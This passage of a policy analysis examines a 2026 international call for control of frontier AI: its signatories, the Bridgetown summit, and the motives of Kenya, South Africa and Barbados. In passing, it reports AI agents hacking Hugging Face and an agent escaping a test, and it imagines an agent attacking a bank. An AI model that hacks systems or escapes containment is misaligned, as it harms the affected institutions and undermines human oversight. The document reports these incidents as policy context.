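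These promises would help a country that only imports AI. But the French president's office gave no timetable for keeping them and no penalties for breaking them, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Who signed

News reports disagree about how many countries initially backed the September call. The Finnish page lists 22 people, including Finland's president and prime minister and one signatory for the European Commission, which leaves 20 states. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21, so another government may have signed in the meantime. Global Issues reported that on 20 November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states and the Commission but did not name the newcomers.

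The launch list included only two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, and none from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. In the table below, the February 2025 column refers to a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris AI summit. The Prime Minister of Canada and *Statement at Paris Summit re inclusive AI* (2025) both list its signatories.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Inclusive AI statement, February 2025 | September 2026 call, at launch | Paris Call, first list |
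|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barbados | No | No | No | No |

Eight of these governments signed at Bletchley, and Kenya was the only one of the eight to sign at the September 2026 launch. The 2023 signatures were probably weak evidence of interest in frontier risk, so the fall may not mean that interest declined. The British government had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and nearly every country in the room signed, so a guest would have needed a reason to refuse. To sign at the 2026 launch, a government had to decide within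 days to join something that Norway and Finland had only just written.

The first list of signatories to the Paris Call was even shorter. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten AI companies. Bahrain is the only one of these countries that might count as part of the Global South, and it is rich. The leaders of Sierra Leone, Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but their countries are not on that list. France had invited only about 50 participants, so most governments had no chance to sign that day. By 20 November, Gill counted 17 states, and some of the later signatories may well be poorer countries.

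A government's absence from a launch list is weak evidence of opposition. France and Britain were not on the September list, even though each had hosted an AI summit. India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria could be among the 12 states that joined later.

Governments seldom explain why they haven't signed something, so the motives of these four mostly have to be inferred. At the UN that same week, India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and an institution that watches for capability thresholds could one day restrict Indian models. Nigeria's vice president spoke of "paranoia" about AI, which suggests that the government saw little need for the call. But President Bola Tinubu's government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. It may have changed its mind or never thought much about the declaration's wording.

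It is less clear why Brazil and Indonesia didn't sign. Cai and Guan's types of country don't explain it, because the United Arab Emirates, which signed, is the same type as Brazil, and Singapore, which also signed, is the same type as Indonesia. Kenya and Nigeria also share a type but made different choices. A government's general approach to AI policy therefore did little to determine whether it signed.

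### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados was not on any of the first lists, but on 23 November it hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN. More than 250 people took part in person or online, according to the Berliner Zeitung. The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda. They did not plan to negotiate an agreement, so the closing declaration was the hosts' own. Attending did not commit a government to it.

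UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to draw up, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. Gill stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own AI safety systems.

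That is a different kind of proposal from the one in the September call. An international institution that verified what companies do could help prevent a dangerous training run, if powerful states supported it. A framework for national systems would mostly help countries judge the AI they import and deal with incidents. Delegates from poorer countries had asked for this kind of help in Geneva in July, and it is easier to agree on because it doesn't require the United States or China to accept inspections. Apart from the independent evaluation of advanced models, it does much less about loss of control. Guterres did not settle who would evaluate the models or what would happen if one failed.

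The deadline may slip because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to run most of the talks. Guterres promised to recommend that the next secretary-general pay special attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

Funding is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the declaration named no donors. Shared equally among 130 Global South countries, that would be about $23 million each, which could pay for a respectable testing team in a small state. The full $3 billion is about 0.4 per cent of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026, and it would not be only for safety. The existing UN-supported network for this work has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN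 chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted firmer measures. She agreed with an interviewer that a frontier AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have an "off button" for emergencies. The button would be a condition of sale. She also argued that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

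The two demands deal with different dangers. An off switch in a purchase contract works on systems Barbados has bought, such as a model that handles tax records and starts to behave strangely. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank during a company's own tests. Liability could cover such an attack and would give the company a reason to prevent one. But a Barbadian court can't easily collect from a company with no property in Barbados, so the bank would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment.

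The Paris Call could help with this if governments keep their promise to clarify responsibility for harm across borders. In a video message to the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron went further and argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. A group that included France, Canada and the Netherlands might be able to impose such a condition, but so far Macron has only argued for it in a speech.

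Mottley's reasons went beyond frontier risk. In TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*, she warns that inequality will grow if a few rich regions keep the capacity to develop and govern AI, and calls for local infrastructure, data and training. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, and that it should spread faster in the Global South. Most governments there would probably agree with both statements.

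### What set the timing

The best record of how the September call began is Støre's 16 September interview in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said it was thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses, and that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He was already talking to colleagues abroad and expected to discuss the subject at the UN the following week. The call came out five days after the interview.

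About a week before the interview, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,000 American AI workers signed an appeal to slow down. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all spoke up within days.

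The companies' warnings fit the timing of the call better than the incidents do, since the call came about two months after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But the incidents probably made the warnings easier to believe, and the signatories cited both. The heads of leading AI companies had also warned about extinction in a one-sentence public statement in May 2023, before any AI agent had escaped from a test. Governments followed that with the Bletchley Declaration, in which they used alarming language but asked for little. Two cases can't prove much, but it would make sense if leaders hold a meeting in response to warnings and only ask for tests after a real break-in.

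Advocacy alone does not explain well why Norway and Finland launched their call in 2026, since campaigners had made a similar request at the same venue a year earlier. At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* compared the long series of such appeals to "screaming into the void". With less than a month left before the campaigners' deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines.

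Advocates may still have affected what the leaders asked for. A government that wants to respond within five days needs ready-made ideas, and researchers had been proposing independent evaluation, incident reports and capability thresholds for years. AI Safety Connect, which holds events beside the summits, was one of four civil society organisations to sign the Paris Call. That shows it had access to the organisers, but not that it changed the text. Early drafts, if published, would help to show whether advocates had any influence.

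### Why Kenya, South Africa and Barbados moved

The warnings explain the date, but they can't explain the list of signatories, because every government could read the same news.

Poverty doesn't explain the list either. Signing costs almost nothing, and Kenya is poorer per person than Brazil or Indonesia. Access to the right meetings doesn't explain it either. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Brazil, India and Kenya were all guests at the G7 summit in June 2026, where several heads of AI companies were present. Of the three, only Kenya signed in September.

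Diplomacy is a good explanation for Kenya's decision to sign. On the day of the launch, President William Ruto and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, co-chaired a meeting of the AI Middle Powers Coalition in New York, according to KBC's *Ruto calls for stronger global cooperation on AI*. It would have been awkward for Ruto to chair that meeting and then decline to sign Stubb's statement. Kenya had also been active on AI safety before the company heads' warnings. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported on 17 September that talks about AI safety had gained momentum since a session between Ruto and Macron at a summit in Nairobi. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had been in talks with Anthropic since June.

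Ruto's speech at the coalition meeting was mostly about dependence. He warned against supplying the minerals, energy and data for AI and then buying back the results at a premium, and said that AI governance must be "globally shaped, not globally imposed". KBC's account doesn't mention AI escaping human control. Kenya could still sign because the call included a promise not to widen the gap between countries and a goal of having testing expertise in every region. A government with different worries about AI can support controls on frontier models if the same document covers its concerns.

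There is less evidence about South Africa's reasons for signing. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed, but the country's foreign minister talked at the UN about minerals and Africa's part in writing the rules for AI. South Africa had chaired the G20 in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, so its diplomats knew the subject and many of the people involved. That is a plausible reason for signing, but Brazil had chaired the G20 the year before and did not sign at launch.

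Earlier speeches may be a better guide to which governments signed the September call. In Iluobe and Selvan's ratings of how prominent safety was in speeches made before the call, the two signatories, Kenya and South Africa, came just behind Morocco and ahead of the other seven states. Two states picked at random from the ten would both be in the top three only one time in 15. The ratings of written strategies were a much poorer guide. However, two signatories are too few to establish a rule, and Morocco did not sign despite ranking highest.

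In Barbados's case, the leader probably matters most. Several other Caribbean states are just as small, as dependent on foreign technology and as short of staff, but only Barbados co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety. Prime Minister Mottley had already turned a small country's vulnerability into a global campaign when she launched the Bridgetown Initiative on climate finance in 2022. UN Secretary-General Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats on 16 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), and had only a few months left in office. With her prominence and his urgency, they could arrange a meeting that neither could easily have held alone.

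If this is right, advocates could gain more from finding a few interested leaders than from waiting for poorer countries in general to become richer or better represented. But a policy that depends on one leader may end if that leader loses an election.

### Laws and money

After the September launch, Nick Moes of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, welcomed the call but said that governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to it, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026). Public reports up to early December show no new law on frontier AI, and no new money for testing it, from Kenya, South Africa or Barbados. That isn't surprising, since few parliaments could pass a technology law in less than 11 weeks.

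Kenya has done the most. On 22 September, the day after the call, it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that covers training, research, public services and "AI safety and evaluation". Pulse Kenya's *Kenya signs AI deal with Anthropic as Ruto leads UN delegation* (2026) reports that Kenyan law will govern any use of public data. But Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two sides set out no specific projects.

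The agreement with Anthropic could make Kenya better at supervising frontier AI, because Kenyan researchers might learn to evaluate advanced models by working with people who build them. Few African governments could arrange that for themselves. But a ministry that relies on Anthropic to train its staff may hesitate to criticise the company. Kenya also has a practical reason to want information from AI companies. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) says that Anthropic had named the country in a threat report only days earlier. The threat report can't have started the relationship, since the talks began in June.

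South Africa still has no national AI policy, having withdrawn its draft in April. Barbados at least committed officials' time and some money to the summit, which is more than signing requires. India, which did not sign at the launch, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. The institute has concentrated on problems such as bias and deepfakes, but its staff could later work on frontier models. India is therefore ahead of South Africa in building institutions, although the list of signatories suggests the opposite.

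The European Union has the main binding law among the September signatories, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should use such powers before they negotiate new ones. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would work sooner than a global agreement, which would take years.

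That criticism is fair for European and American governments, which have authority over large AI companies and could start using it now. It applies less well to Kenya, which has no such authority. Signing a call for an international agreement is therefore closer to a real policy for Kenya than for Germany.

Kenya could still act on its own, for example by requiring companies that sell AI to the state to report serious incidents, or by paying a few people to check the test results that companies publish. Such work would need money in a budget. The next financial year starts in April 2027 in South Africa and Barbados, and in July in Kenya.
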